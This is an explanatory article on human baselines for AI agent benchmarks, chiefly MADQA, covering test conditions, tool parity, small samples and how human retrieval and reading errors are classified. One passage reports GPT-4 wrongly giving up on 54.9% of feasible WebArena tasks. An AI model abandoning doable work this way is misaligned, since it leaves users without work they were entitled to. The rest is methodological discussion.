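# Human baselines for AI agent benchmarks: why people with the same tools still make retrieval, reading and attention errors

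## What a human baseline is and what it is used for

A human baseline is people's measured performance on an AI test under stated conditions. Researchers collect one so that readers can compare an AI system's score with it. People often fall short of a perfect score, even on questions that look easy. MADQA, which tests how well AI systems find answers in a large collection of documents, includes the question "What types of pants are not allowed at MTM?" MTM is an organisation whose dress code is among the documents. One participant found the right section of the dress code but overlooked the "not" and listed the pants that MTM permits. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), the paper that introduced MADQA, calls this "negation blindness" and counts it as a genuine human mistake, not a fault in the test. People using the same search tool as the AI systems, as this participant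 did, missed between a sixth and a fifth of the questions.

### Benchmarks, agents and search

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can test a new AI system and compare its result with earlier ones. The scoring depends on an answer key, which lists what the benchmark treats as correct. MADQA's key gives the accepted answer to each question, sometimes in several wordings, and the smallest set of pages that supports it. If a question asks for the most expensive spaghetti on two restaurant menus, the key lists pages from both menus, even though the answer appears on only one.

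An agent is an AI model that works in several steps and calls tools before it answers. A tool call is a short, structured request that the model writes and ordinary software carries out. MADQA's basic agent has one tool for finding evidence, a search engine. The model reads the question and writes a query, and the software returns images of the five best-matching pages. The model looks at them and either writes another query or submits an answer with its sources. It must answer by the tenth round.

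The search engine uses BM25, a common keyword search method that doesn't account for meaning. It ranks pages by how often the query's words occur in them, and gives rare words more weight. Each repeat of a word adds less than the one before, and long pages score lower for the same matches because they contain more words overall. If someone searches for "pants allowed" in a collection where thousands of pages contain "allowed" and only a few dozen contain "pants", a dress-code page with "pants" twice and "allowed" once will rank above an equally long page of festival rules with "pants" once and "allowed" five times. The festival page has six matches to the dress code's three, but the dress code has more of the rare word. The same query would give the same ranking if the person wanted to know which pants are forbidden, so they have to read the pages to find out what is allowed and what isn't.

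Search can go wrong before any reading starts, so researchers sometimes remove it to see which errors remain. In an oracle condition, they give people or agents the correct pages and ask only for the answer. The difference between the oracle score and the ordinary score shows roughly how much searching lowers performance. For people, the difference also reflects a lighter mental load, as *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* points out, because they don't have to search.

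### MADQA's task

Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues presented the MADQA benchmark at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections* (2026). A person or an agent receives one question and a collection of 800 PDF files (18,619 pages), including annual reports, tax forms, search warrants, menus and school yearbooks. They have to return a short answer (a name, a number, a yes or no, sometimes a list) and cite the pages that support it. The answer must come from the files, not general knowledge. *Accuracy at What Cost?* (2026), an article by Snowflake, the data company that led the project, calls this rule "closed-world". People wrote all 2,250 questions, 500 of which form the test set. Most need a single page, but about one in six needs several. One of these asks for the total excess permit revenue in Minnesota from 2014 to 2019. No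 single document covers the whole period, so the solver has to find two yearly reports and add up figures from both.

### Three uses of a human score

The most basic reason to collect a human score is to show that people can do the tasks at all. Without such a check, a low AI score might only mean that the questions are broken. For *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of elementary questions, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had four people answer each of 315 candidate questions and kept only those that at least three people got right. Some solvability checks involve hardly any human test-takers. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests understanding of industrial machines, backs its answers with written derivations and code that readers can rerun. It notes that this shows the items are solvable but does not measure human accuracy.

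A human score can also define "human-level" performance. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported that the new model scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". Claims that a model is "superhuman" often rely on the same kind of comparison. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), for example, uses the word for scores above the average human accuracy on a benchmark's questions.

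*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding baseline, in which a large sample of people do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. The AI system's result is the percentage of those people it outperforms. Comparing the system with the human average alone cannot show whether it is just above the median or at the 99th percentile. If people average 72%, the best of them may score 75% or 95%, so an AI score of 75% could match the best people or fall well below them.

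Researchers also use human baselines to compare how people and agents work. For this purpose, a record of what people did matters as much as their scores. MADQA's software logged every query, page view and time stamp while people took the test, so researchers can compare how a person and an agent reached an answer. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can build working AI agents, had two people attempt each task under conditions close to the agent's, with a soft limit of four hours. It treats these attempts as points of comparison, not as model solutions. Two people are far too few to establish how people in general would score, but comparing their scores with the agents' still helps show which tasks are hard for each. Human and agent scores were strongly correlated across tasks (about 0.81).

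A benchmark can use different human measurements for these purposes. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) does this with a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. To establish that the games are solvable, the foundation tested people and found that they can solve every one. It sets the human level separately, by counting the actions people need in a game they have never seen before. An AI system beats the benchmark when it is at least as efficient with its actions as people are, averaged over the games that the foundation keeps private. The action count also helps compare working methods, since a system that blindly tries one move after another will use far more actions.

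### Why a solvability check makes a poor yardstick

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmark papers and counted 146 with one and 305 without. Even when a paper reports a baseline, a score collected to show that tasks are solvable often cannot be used to determine what counts as "human-level" performance, for several separate reasons.

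The way questions are selected can raise a human baseline. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 candidate questions, and individual answers were correct 80.3% of the time. On the 136 questions in the finished benchmark, the figure is 90.8%. The team had first dropped the 64 questions that fewer than three of the four people solved, then another 115 for ambiguity and similar faults. Their counts imply that the first step accounts for the whole rise, because accuracy on the 251 questions that passed it was already 90.8% (912 correct answers out of 1,004). The three-out-of-four rule also guaranteed a score of at least 75% on those questions. Since the team used the same answers to choose the questions and to score the people, a fresh group would probably do somewhat worse on the same 136.

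The team also filtered that benchmark's questions in the opposite direction for AI, keeping only those that at least one of five AI models got wrong at least once in four tries. This suits a benchmark meant to find questions that are easy for people but that AI systems still get wrong. It also means the gap between the human and AI scores partly results from how the team chose the questions.

Test conditions also affect human scores. A solvability check only has to show that people can answer the questions under some reasonable conditions, so its makers have little reason to control or describe them. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much conditions change the result. The study took 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks and cut each down to two answer options. It varied whether people saw the image for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and whether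 they read the question before or after seeing it. Accuracy among the online participants ranged from 66.9% in the hardest condition to 81.0% in the easiest. Of 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the people who glimpsed the image before reading the question, and six beat those who read the question first and had unlimited viewing time. Whether the other seven counted as above or below "human-level" therefore depended on viewing time and question order, which most benchmark papers don't report.

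Three of the ten benchmarks came with a published human score, and Kang and colleagues compared these with the best of their own four arrangements:

| Benchmark | Published human score | Best score in the controlled test |
|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 89.5% | 87.5% |
| MMVP | 95.7% | 82.5% |
| V* | 98.95% | 60.6% |

The comparison is rough, since the published scores cover each benchmark in full and in its original format. In V*, where the task is to find small details in large images, the controlled test allowed no zooming, and its score of 60.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Still, a model that scored 80% on V* would be well below people by the published score and well above them by the controlled one. Kang and colleagues do not blame the earlier teams, whose human scores were only meant to show that the tasks were solvable. Winoground's score held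 up well, so such a score can be a fair reference, but a reader usually cannot tell whether it is. Of the 101 benchmark papers that Kang and colleagues audited, 52 gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a score without the number of participants.

Some published human scores describe the combined answers of a group rather than the performance of one person. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined the human scores for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests. For several of the tests, the score came from a majority vote among four or five people, and some tests admitted only workers who had done well enough in a trial round. A majority vote is a sensible way to check whether people can agree on an answer, but it hides individual mistakes. If five people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the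 majority is right about 94% of the time. An AI system that scored 90% would then be below the "human" score, even though it was more accurate than any of the five people.

A human figure may also come from a different test. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through behavioural experiments from psychology, takes most of its human figures from earlier studies and warns against reading them as a comparison with people tested on its own platform. The images in its visual recognition task are probably easier than the photographs in the original study, so people would likely beat the borrowed baseline on the new version. Comparison with that baseline therefore makes an agent's score look better than it should.

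Some human scores are assumed rather than measured. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares people and AI on a range of tests. For two of them, office work in TheAgentCompany and household tasks for robots, it sets the human score at 100% because people routinely do such things. That figure is harmless as shorthand for "people can do this", but as a baseline it is a score that no AI system can exceed and that real people would probably sometimes fall short of.

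MADQA has human scores from both an oracle condition and a search condition. The oracle scores, from people who were given the right pages, can show that the questions have findable answers. The search scores, from people who used the same search tool as the agents, allow a comparison of methods and could serve as the standard for human-level performance. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* also describes the search baseline as a way to establish "a meaningful upper bound", which is harder to defend because an agent can correctly answer a question that a person got wrong. In the image study by Kang and colleagues, all 20 models, including those that did worse than people overall, correctly answered at least 32 questions that most people had missed.

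## How a human baseline is built: people, tools, time and instructions

To build a human baseline, researchers decide who takes the test, which tasks they attempt, what tools and how much time they get, what instructions they receive, what the software records and how the answers are scored. Any of these choices can shift the result by several percentage points. MADQA's human test is a useful example because its makers describe most of the steps.

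### MADQA's test, step by step

The human baseline in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* covered all 500 questions. Participants worked on a purpose-built web page with the question at the top, a search bar below it, and a sidebar showing their progress, past searches and chosen sources. The team split the questions into 20 batches of 25 and named each batch after a constellation to track the work anonymously.

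People used the agents' keyword search engine, which searches text that software has extracted from the page images. A search for two words returns pages that contain both. Like the agents, people could also write AND, OR or NOT between words, put an exact phrase in quotation marks, or end a word with an asterisk, so "car\*" also finds "carriage". These commands take some care to use, because a search for "pants NOT allowed" returns pages that mention pants and do not contain the word "allowed", so it would miss a dress code with the heading "Pants that are not allowed".

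When a search returned a promising page, participants could browse the rest of that document in a PDF viewer. They marked the supporting pages with a button and typed the answer into a box, putting each item of a list on its own line. The software logged their searches, the results of each query, the pages they viewed and the pages they finally cited. Their answers and citations were scored in the same way as the agents'.

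Half of the questions took people two minutes or less, and the average was 3.3 minutes. At that average, a batch of 25 questions takes about 80 minutes, and answering every question in the test once takes about 27 hours.

The published protocol does not give the number of participants, how the team recruited them, what they earned, whether they had a time limit or how many people answered each question. The analysis assigns every question a single human result, right or wrong, which suggests one answer per question. The 20 batches could have come from 20 people or from two, so one careless participant could have affected anywhere from a twentieth to half of the answers. It is also unclear whether the same people took the search test and the oracle test, in which they received the correct pages. If they did, and the oracle test came second, some of the improvement could come from having seen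 the questions before.

### Choosing people and tasks

Human testing is slow and expensive, so most teams test a few people on a sample of the tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum and other websites, and wrote 812 tasks for agents to do on them. They made the tasks by filling in different details in templates such as "create an account on one site identical to my account on another". For the human baseline, five computer science graduate students did one task from each of 170 templates, averaging 110 seconds per task. They succeeded on 78.24% of the tasks, or 133 of 170, which is consistent with one attempt per task. VisualWebArena, a follow-up whose tasks also depend on images, used seven students and 230 tasks.

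*MERRIN* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests search on the open web with 162 questions that require evidence from images, video or other non-text sources. Five undergraduates attempted a random 50 of them. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark by the data company Databricks, contains questions about nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins. For its human baseline, three people answered 30 questions drawn at random from the full OfficeQA set, not the Pro selection. For *AGORA* (2026), a test of answering questions from workplace documents, graduate researchers answered 40 questions, five from each of eight subject areas.

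| Benchmark | Tasks people attempted | Participants | Conditions | Margin of error at a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADQA | 500 | Number not stated | Agents' search engine plus a PDF viewer | ±4 points |
| VisualWebArena | 230 | 7 students | The test websites | ±5 points |
| WebArena | 170 | 5 graduate students | The test websites, with guidelines close to the agents' | ±6 points |
| MERRIN | 50 | 5 undergraduates | Ordinary web search, no AI help | ±11 points |
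| AGORA | 40 | Graduate researchers | Agents' text search, inside an editor | ±12 points |
| OfficeQA Pro | 30 | 3 people who had helped write the benchmark | Same instructions as the agents | ±14 points |

The last column is a rough 95% margin, calculated as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers (here 0.8) and n is the number of tasks. It assumes one answer per task and independent answers. A group that would score 80% on a very large set of similar questions could easily score 70% or 90% on a set of 30. Thirty questions are therefore too few to tell whether an agent is a few points better or worse than people, but they can still reveal a large gap.

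This margin covers only chance in the choice of tasks. The choice of people adds uncertainty that more questions do not remove. If five people share the tasks equally, and four are right 80% of the time but the fifth only 60%, the group's score falls from 80% to 76%. A team can estimate this effect by having several people answer the same questions. With only one answer per question, as in the designs above, the team cannot tell whether a wrong answer reflects a hard question or a careless person.

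The participants are also mostly students and researchers. Computer science graduate students probably handle code repositories and website settings better than most adults do, so WebArena's baseline measures the performance of a skilled group. This group suits a comparison with competent computer users, but it is far from the broad sample of adults that Burnell and colleagues recommend. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which tests understanding of Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, describes its participants' skills more precisely. They used office software at a professional level but had no special knowledge of the files' subjects.

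Teams also have to choose a fair sample of tasks. *AGORA* drew its 40 questions at random but required each AI model's score on them to stay close to its score on the whole benchmark. The sample is therefore about as hard as the full benchmark for the models, but not necessarily for people, who may find different questions difficult. MADQA used all 500 of its test questions for its human test, but those had been selected from 2,250. The team reserved 100 places for questions that at most one of 16 AI models had answered correctly, and filled the rest with questions that best separated strong models from weak ones. The human score therefore applies to questions chosen partly because AI models found them hard.

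Missing answers can affect a human baseline as much as the sample does. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, people answered 96.6% of the PowerPoint questions and 91.9% of the Word questions, but only 76% of the Excel ones. They scored 45.9% on the Excel questions they answered. Their score on the full set would have been about 35% if they had got all the remaining questions wrong, and about 59% if they had got them all right. A fair comparison would score the AI models on the same 76%, which is possible because the benchmark scores people and models question by question.

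Wang and colleagues did not match the questions in this way. They compare people's 71.4% on the sample with the best agent's average of 40.1% over all 162 questions. The 31-point difference is too large for sampling error alone to explain, but its exact size is uncertain. The human percentages also fit 49 answers better than 50, so one answer may be missing from the calculation. A score of 35 out of 49 is 71.4%, while any score out of 50 would be a whole-number percentage.

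### What "the same tools" leaves unequal

Tool parity means giving people and agents the same tools, documents and limits, which removes an obvious source of unfairness. In MERRIN, for example, people could watch videos, which made up 28% of the sources they used, but the AI models' built-in search tools could not process video. When Wang and colleagues added a video tool to four of Google's Gemini models, accuracy rose by an average of 5.7 points, so part of the original gap between people and models came from the difference in tools.

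*AGORA* gave people and agents nearly the same tools. People worked in a text editor that contained only the relevant document collection, and searched it with the same program that the agents used. They scored 82.5%, against 60.0% for the best model on the same 40 questions. The same search program can still be easier for one side to use, because a person sees results in a window designed for people, while an agent has to write a command and read its output as text.

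*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* describes people and agents in MADQA as working under "identical constraints", but only people have a PDF viewer. If a search finds a table and the total is on the next page, a person can turn the page, while an agent has to think of a new query that brings that page into its five results. Counting searches therefore misses some of people's work, because they can examine several pages after one search.

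Agents are also limited to ten rounds, while the instructions to people mention no similar limit. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score among the agents and matches people at 82.2% when it can use all ten rounds, but it scores below both people and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three rounds or fewer.

A person can have the same access to pages as an agent but not enough time to read them. The MADQA collection contains 12.2 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or very roughly 500 words per page. An agent receives five pages at once and can process all of them before it writes its next query. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about ten minutes for the same five pages, five times as long as people typically spent on a whole question. People therefore have to skim, and they also have to type each query by hand. The agent's reading adds computing costs, which a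 comparison of accuracy does not include.

People have an advantage across questions because they can use what they learned earlier, while MADQA's agent begins each question with only its instructions and the question. A person working through 25 questions can remember that the collection contains several years of the same report, or that a certain agency uses an unusual word for "fine". *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* suggests giving agents this kind of memory. Within a single question, the agent has the advantage because its working text keeps every page it has received, while a person has to remember the details or go back to the page.

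AI models also bring knowledge from their training. When the MADQA team asked six models to guess the answers without any documents, the models got an average of 11.2% of the test questions right. GPT-5 did best, at 15.2%, and chance accounts for only about three points of that. People know some facts too, but GPT-5 recalled the founding year of a particular fried-chicken restaurant, which few people would remember. Testing models without the documents shows how large this advantage could be, but rules about tools cannot remove it.

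Prior practice can give people an advantage, but a study can limit it. The three people in OfficeQA Pro's baseline had helped write the benchmark, so they probably knew the layout of its source bulletins and the style of its questions better than a newcomer. *AGORA* did not let people answer questions they had helped create, and it hid the correct answers and the recommended ways to find them. These rules stop people from relying on remembered answers, but people who have written similar questions still have useful experience. Agents can also benefit from a form of practice when developers revise their instructions after watching them fail.

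Incentives are harder to match because an agent has no wage and does not get bored. Participants who earn a fixed amount per question gain by finishing quickly. An hourly wage removes that pressure but does not reward people for checking their answers, as a bonus for correct answers would. Unless a paper reports how participants were paid, readers cannot tell whether the human score reflects people's best work or only the effort that the pay made worthwhile.

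### Instructions and time limits

The same instructions can affect people and agents differently. Zhou and colleagues included some impossible WebArena tasks, such as finding a phone number that the website does not list, and told both students and agents to stop if a task seemed impossible. The students recognised all the impossible tasks and completed 77.3% of the others. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that could be done. When the team removed this instruction, GPT-4's overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%. The paper's summary compares the higher figure with the students' 78.24%, although the students were still given the instruction. This difference favours the agent, which still scored about 64 percentage points lower, but a similar difference could change which side scores higher when the results are closer.

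MADQA also gives agents and people different instructions. It tells agents that the answer is definitely in the documents, that they should try synonyms or abbreviations if a search finds nothing, and that they should answer in as few words as possible, preferably the document's own. The five published steps for people explain the search commands, citations and answer box but include none of this. A person who does not know that an answer must exist has more reason to give up after several failed searches. Someone may have told participants these things outside the written steps, but the protocol does not mention it.

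Time limits can change both the human score and the gap between people and agents. In MERRIN, people averaged 4.1 minutes per question. When Wang and colleagues counted every answer that took more than five minutes as wrong, human accuracy fell from 71.4% to 59.2% and the best agent's fell from 40.1% to 34.0%, which reduced the gap from 31 points to 25. But nobody worked under a five-minute limit. People who know they have five minutes may search faster or guess before time runs out, so a real limit could give a different score.

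### An experiment on test conditions

Kang and colleagues tested the effect of conditions directly, using the image questions described above. Of the 101 benchmark papers they audited, one gave a time limit for its human participants and one gave their screen resolution. No one can repeat the other human tests without these details, though their absence does not show that the tests were careless.

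Of the experiment's 153 participants, 100 worked online and 20 in a laboratory, and each of these 120 answered 240 questions with two answer options. The other 33, also online, each answered 192 questions with the original two to five options. Together they produced 35,136 answers. The team rotated the conditions so that each question appeared in all four and easy questions could not favour one condition. Online participants held a credit card against the screen and adjusted a rectangle to match it, which let the software show images at the same physical size on different monitors. Attention checks helped the team exclude people who were not trying.

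Accuracy among the online participants was as follows:

| Time with the image | Question shown only after the image | Question also shown before it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| As long as the person wanted | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points when people could look for as long as they liked, but only 1.8 points when they had an 80-millisecond glimpse. Advance knowledge helps people direct their search, and a glimpse that short generally doesn't give them time to move their eyes. The overall range was 14 points, large enough to affect whether some models beat people, and it was 24 points on one benchmark of everyday scenes. Image size mattered much less, with a difference of 2.7 points between the smallest and largest images.

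The 14-point range includes a condition that allowed only a glimpse, which would not be used to test document reading. The two conditions without a time limit are closer to ordinary work. They differ by about five points, which is still larger than many differences between leading models. The number of answer options had a stronger effect than viewing conditions. Restoring the original options on 192 questions lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points, mainly because guessing became harder. A human score from a two-option test therefore cannot serve as the baseline for an AI model that chooses among five options.

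Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first, letting them look for as long as they want, and giving them the same answer options and scoring as the models. If a question depends on small details, people should be able to zoom in. If they can't, researchers should label the score as limited by the display. This also applies to scanned PDFs, where faint handwriting may be readable on a large monitor but not on a laptop.

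### Reporting the conditions and checking for hidden AI use

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological abilities, but its items on human baselines suit other benchmarks too. At a minimum, a report should give the number of participants, their qualifications and scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, it should also explain how the team recruited and motivated them, how long a typical question took, how uncertain the scores are and how the human test differed from the AI test. It should also mention problems such as participants who ignored instructions.

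Of the items on this list, MADQA describes in detail the tools people used and the time they actually spent, and it gives an uncertainty range for the score. It does not report the number of people or their qualifications, recruitment and pay. WebArena and MERRIN report the number of people and their level of education, but describe individual searches and page views in less detail. McCaslin and colleagues did not design their standard for these benchmarks, so the omissions do not violate it, but they do limit what a reader can conclude, especially from a small difference between people and an agent.

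The standard includes motivation because a poorly motivated group produces a baseline that is too low, which makes an AI model look more threatening than it is in a test of dangerous abilities and makes an agent look better by comparison in a test like MADQA. As an example of good reporting, McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical group of 15 experts who earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores and may use the internet but not AI tools.

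If participants secretly use a chatbot despite a ban on AI tools, the human baseline partly measures AI performance. This would probably lower the human score on MERRIN's questions, where the best agent scored far below people, and would raise it on questions that AI models answer better than people. It would also make human and AI mistakes look more alike, which would bias any study of how they differ.

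MADQA's design discourages some forms of cheating. A chatbot without the documents can answer only a small share of the questions, so a participant would still have to find the right pages and copy or photograph them. The oracle condition offers less protection because participants are given those pages. Activity logs can also help reveal cheating, since a correct answer without any search or page view is suspicious, although the participant may have guessed or remembered it. In MERRIN, by contrast, participants recorded their own sources, and a person hiding chatbot use would leave it off the list. Testing people in a supervised room, as Kang and colleagues did with 20 of their participants, makes secret AI use harder, but it costs more and limits who can take part.

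## Where people fail between the search and the answer

A person can get a MADQA question wrong by missing the right document, finding the document but not the right page, or drawing the wrong answer from a page they found. The MADQA paper sorts wrong answers into these groups by comparing the pages that a person or agent cited with the pages in the answer key. People cited at least one correct page in more than half of their wrong answers, so failing to find anything relevant explains fewer than half of their errors.

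### The sorting rule

The comparison uses a score called F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the cited pages that are in the answer key. Recall is the share of the key's pages that the person cited. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 if the cited pages match the key exactly and 0 if none of them match. The team calculated it separately for pages and for documents. Someone who cites page 3 of a report when the answer is on page 42 gets a page F1 of 0 but a document F1 of 1. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* uses the two scores to define four kinds of wrong answer:

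| Type of failure | Document F1 | Page F1 | What the person or agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0 | 0 | Cited no correct document |
| Navigation | Above 0 | 0 | Cited a correct document but no correct page |
| Comprehension | Above 0 | Above 0 | Cited at least one correct page but answered wrongly |
| No answer | Not used | Not used | Left the answer blank |

Software can apply this rule to thousands of answers without anyone judging why each one went wrong. The rule relies on an AI grader, which marks each answer as correct, partly correct (the right content in a poor format or with unnecessary additions) or incorrect. Partly correct answers earn half credit in the benchmark's accuracy score, but the sorting rule treats them as correct.

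The rule relies on citations, which are an incomplete record of what someone read. If a person opens the right page, decides it is irrelevant and cites another document, this counts as a retrieval failure under the rule. The team could use its page-view logs to separate these cases from those where the person never opened the page, but the published error figures combine the two.

### What people and agents got wrong

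People answered 86 of the 500 questions incorrectly. Of these errors, 11 were retrieval failures (2.2% of all questions), 23 were navigation failures (4.6%) and 47 were comprehension failures (9.4%). The other five were presumably blank.

The human accuracy score of 82.2% includes half credit for partly correct answers and a correction for the AI grader. In a check of 200 answers, the grader accepted only 98% of those that people considered correct, so the team divides each average score by 0.98. Working backwards gives 392 correct answers, 22 partly correct ones and 86 wrong ones, rather than the 89 wrong answers that 82.2% would otherwise imply. The uncorrected score is 80.6%, which becomes 82.2% after the division.

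The agent figures pool 17 AI models that used the same keyword search. They gave 8,499 answers, of which 3,273 were wrong. The published human percentages are shares of all questions, while the pooled agent percentages are shares of wrong answers, so comparing them directly would be misleading. The table gives both:

| Type of failure | People, share of all answers | Agents, share of all answers | People, share of wrong answers | Agents, share of wrong answers |
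|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 2.2% (11) | 13.7% (1,167) | 12.8% | 35.7% |
| Navigation | 4.6% (23) | 8.9% (753) | 26.7% | 23.0% |
| Comprehension | 9.4% (47) | 11.1% (941) | 54.7% | 28.8% |
| No answer | 1.0% (5) | 4.8% (412) | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| All wrong answers | 17.2% (86) | 38.5% (3,273) | 100% | 100% |

People had slightly fewer comprehension failures per question than agents, but these failures make up a much larger share of people's wrong answers because people made so few of the other errors. Agents were wrong about 21 percentage points more often than people. Retrieval failures account for 11.5 of those points and comprehension failures for 1.7.

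Even that comparison understates people's advantage in reading, because an agent can only misread a page it has found. Assuming that every correct answer came with a correct page, people found at least one such page for 461 questions and got 10% of those wrong, while agents did so in 6,167 cases and got 15% wrong.

The pooled figures combine models with very different results. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and inexpensive model, gave no answer to 48.2% of the questions, or about 241, which is more than half of all the blank answers from the 17 agents. GLM-4.6V Flash, another small model, failed at retrieval on 36.0% of the questions. Among the most accurate agents, comprehension failures are the most common kind, as they are among people.

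Claude Sonnet 4.5 matches people more closely than the pooled agents do. It had retrieval failures on 4.0% of the questions (about 20) and comprehension failures on 8.6% (about 43), compared with 11 and 47 questions for people. The four-question difference in comprehension is far too small to show who reads better, and people's nine-question lead in retrieval could also be chance. Average citation scores were almost identical, with a document F1 of 93.4% for people and 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a page F1 of 79.3% and 79.1%.

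### When a missing page counts as a reading error

One MADQA question asks whether the sodium level in a test was within the normal range. A participant found the sodium result but not the separate page with the table of normal ranges. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* describes this as "incomplete evidence retrieval", but under the paper's own sorting rule, the error would count as a comprehension failure if the participant cited the page with the result.

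The answer depends on both pages, so the key should list both. Someone who cites only the test result has a precision of 1, because the one cited page is correct, and a recall of 0.5, because it is one of two. Page F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Since this is above zero, the answer is grouped with one from a person who found both pages but misread the range, even though the first person needed another search and the second needed to read more carefully.

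Stopping a search too soon cannot cause a comprehension failure on a question with only one page in the answer key, because anyone who cites that page has all the evidence. People found questions that need several pages harder than average, scoring 79.6% when the pages were in one document and 72.0% when they were in different documents. Some of the 47 comprehension failures therefore probably happened because people stopped searching too soon, but the published results do not show how many.

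A stricter rule would reserve "comprehension failure" for answers that cite every page in the key (a recall of 1) and create a separate group for incomplete evidence. The team already has the citations needed to apply this rule. It would still misclassify people who read a page but forgot to cite it, but it would separate the two sodium cases.

The rule can also misclassify errors in the opposite direction. Another participant was asked about a water-related "act" that Pennsylvania introduced, and took the word to mean a deed instead of a law. If this led them to cite a document about a bridge opening, the error would count as a retrieval failure, although it began with the wording of the question. The categories therefore show what evidence a person cited, which is only a rough guide to why they made the error.

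### What changed when people received the right pages

People scored 99.4% in the oracle condition, compared with 82.2% when they searched for themselves. The improvement was largest on questions that needed several documents:

| Questions | With search | With the correct pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.2% | 99.4% | 17.2 points |
| Several pages in one document | 79.6% | 100.0% | 20.4 points |
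| Several documents | 72.0% | 98.0% | 26.0 points |

Borchmann and colleagues conclude that perfect retrieval "eliminates human reasoning errors". They write that mistakes such as overlooking a "not" or confusing two people's roles "almost disappear entirely" when people look at the right place in the document.

The scores support the claim that these errors became rare, although the grader correction makes them look rarer than the raw marks do. Before the division by 0.98, the oracle score was about 97.4%, or 13 lost points out of 500. The correction reduces the loss to about three points. That correction is reasonable if the grader rejects 2% of correct answers, but the 2% estimate comes from only 200 checked answers, and a small error in it matters when the score is so close to 100%. The gap between the two conditions is 16.8 points without the correction and hardly changes with it.

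Even the uncorrected score shows that most comprehension failures went away once people were given the pages. People lost 13 points in the oracle condition, so they gave at most 13 wrong answers. Even if all 13 were among the 47 questions that had produced comprehension failures in the search condition, people got the other 34 fully or partly right.

This is hard to explain because people had already cited a correct page for all 47 of those questions. If they had all the evidence and misread it, giving them the same pages again should not have helped much. In the pants question, for example, the participant had already found the right section of the dress code, and the "not" they missed was in the question, which was the same in both conditions.

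Part of the explanation is that some apparent comprehension failures happened because people were missing a page, as in the sodium case. Someone who receives both the test result and the table of normal ranges doesn't have to find the table. They also don't have to realise that they need it, because receiving both pages suggests that both matter, a hint that people don't get from ordinary search.

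The oracle condition also removes pages that could mislead people. In a search, someone may read several similar reports, each with its own dates, names and totals, and take the answer from the wrong one. People given only the correct pages also don't have to think of queries, compare results or decide when to stop, so they have more time and attention for the question itself. This could help them notice a "not" they would otherwise have missed. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* acknowledges this lighter mental load, but its conclusion about reasoning errors does not separate the effect of the lighter load from the benefit of having the right pages.

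The 17-point gap therefore reflects all the benefits of receiving the pages, not just being spared the search for them, and possibly some familiarity with the questions.

### Evidence from AI models on distracting pages

Experiments with AI models show that extra material can cause errors even when the correct evidence is present. *Progressive Multimodal Search and Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Visual Question Answering* (2025) tested this on questions about images that also require factual knowledge. A model given only the correct text answered 86.6% of the questions correctly. Adding images and text from a search to the correct text lowered its accuracy to 78.7%, and adding text from Google Search as well lowered it to 72.5%.

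In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of missing pages and distraction more directly. Their benchmark consists of questions about charts, tables and other content in PDF documents. They gave AI models either the correct pages or the three pages that a search program ranked highest, then checked whether those three included all the correct ones. They excluded chart questions from this analysis because each chart document has only one page.

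When the search missed a correct page, two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 35 to 39 points lower than they did with the correct pages alone. When it found all of them, these models lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points, so searching was their main problem. Two older Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost 25.9 and 19.9 points even when the three pages included every correct one. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it.

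MADQA's rule would classify those errors as comprehension failures, yet the models made fewer of them when they received only the correct pages. The same may be true of people, but the size of the effect is unknown. In a separate analysis of GPT-5.4, Sourati and colleagues found that missed pages explained 5.1 points of an 8.0-point gap. A similar calculation for people would show how much of MADQA's 17-point gap comes from searching.

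Researchers could test people in a third condition, in which they receive all the correct pages mixed with similar but irrelevant ones, without being told which are which. The drop from the oracle score would show how much the irrelevant pages and the lack of hints matter. The remaining difference between this score and the search score would mostly reflect the work of finding pages. Each person would need different questions in each condition so that practice did not affect the result.

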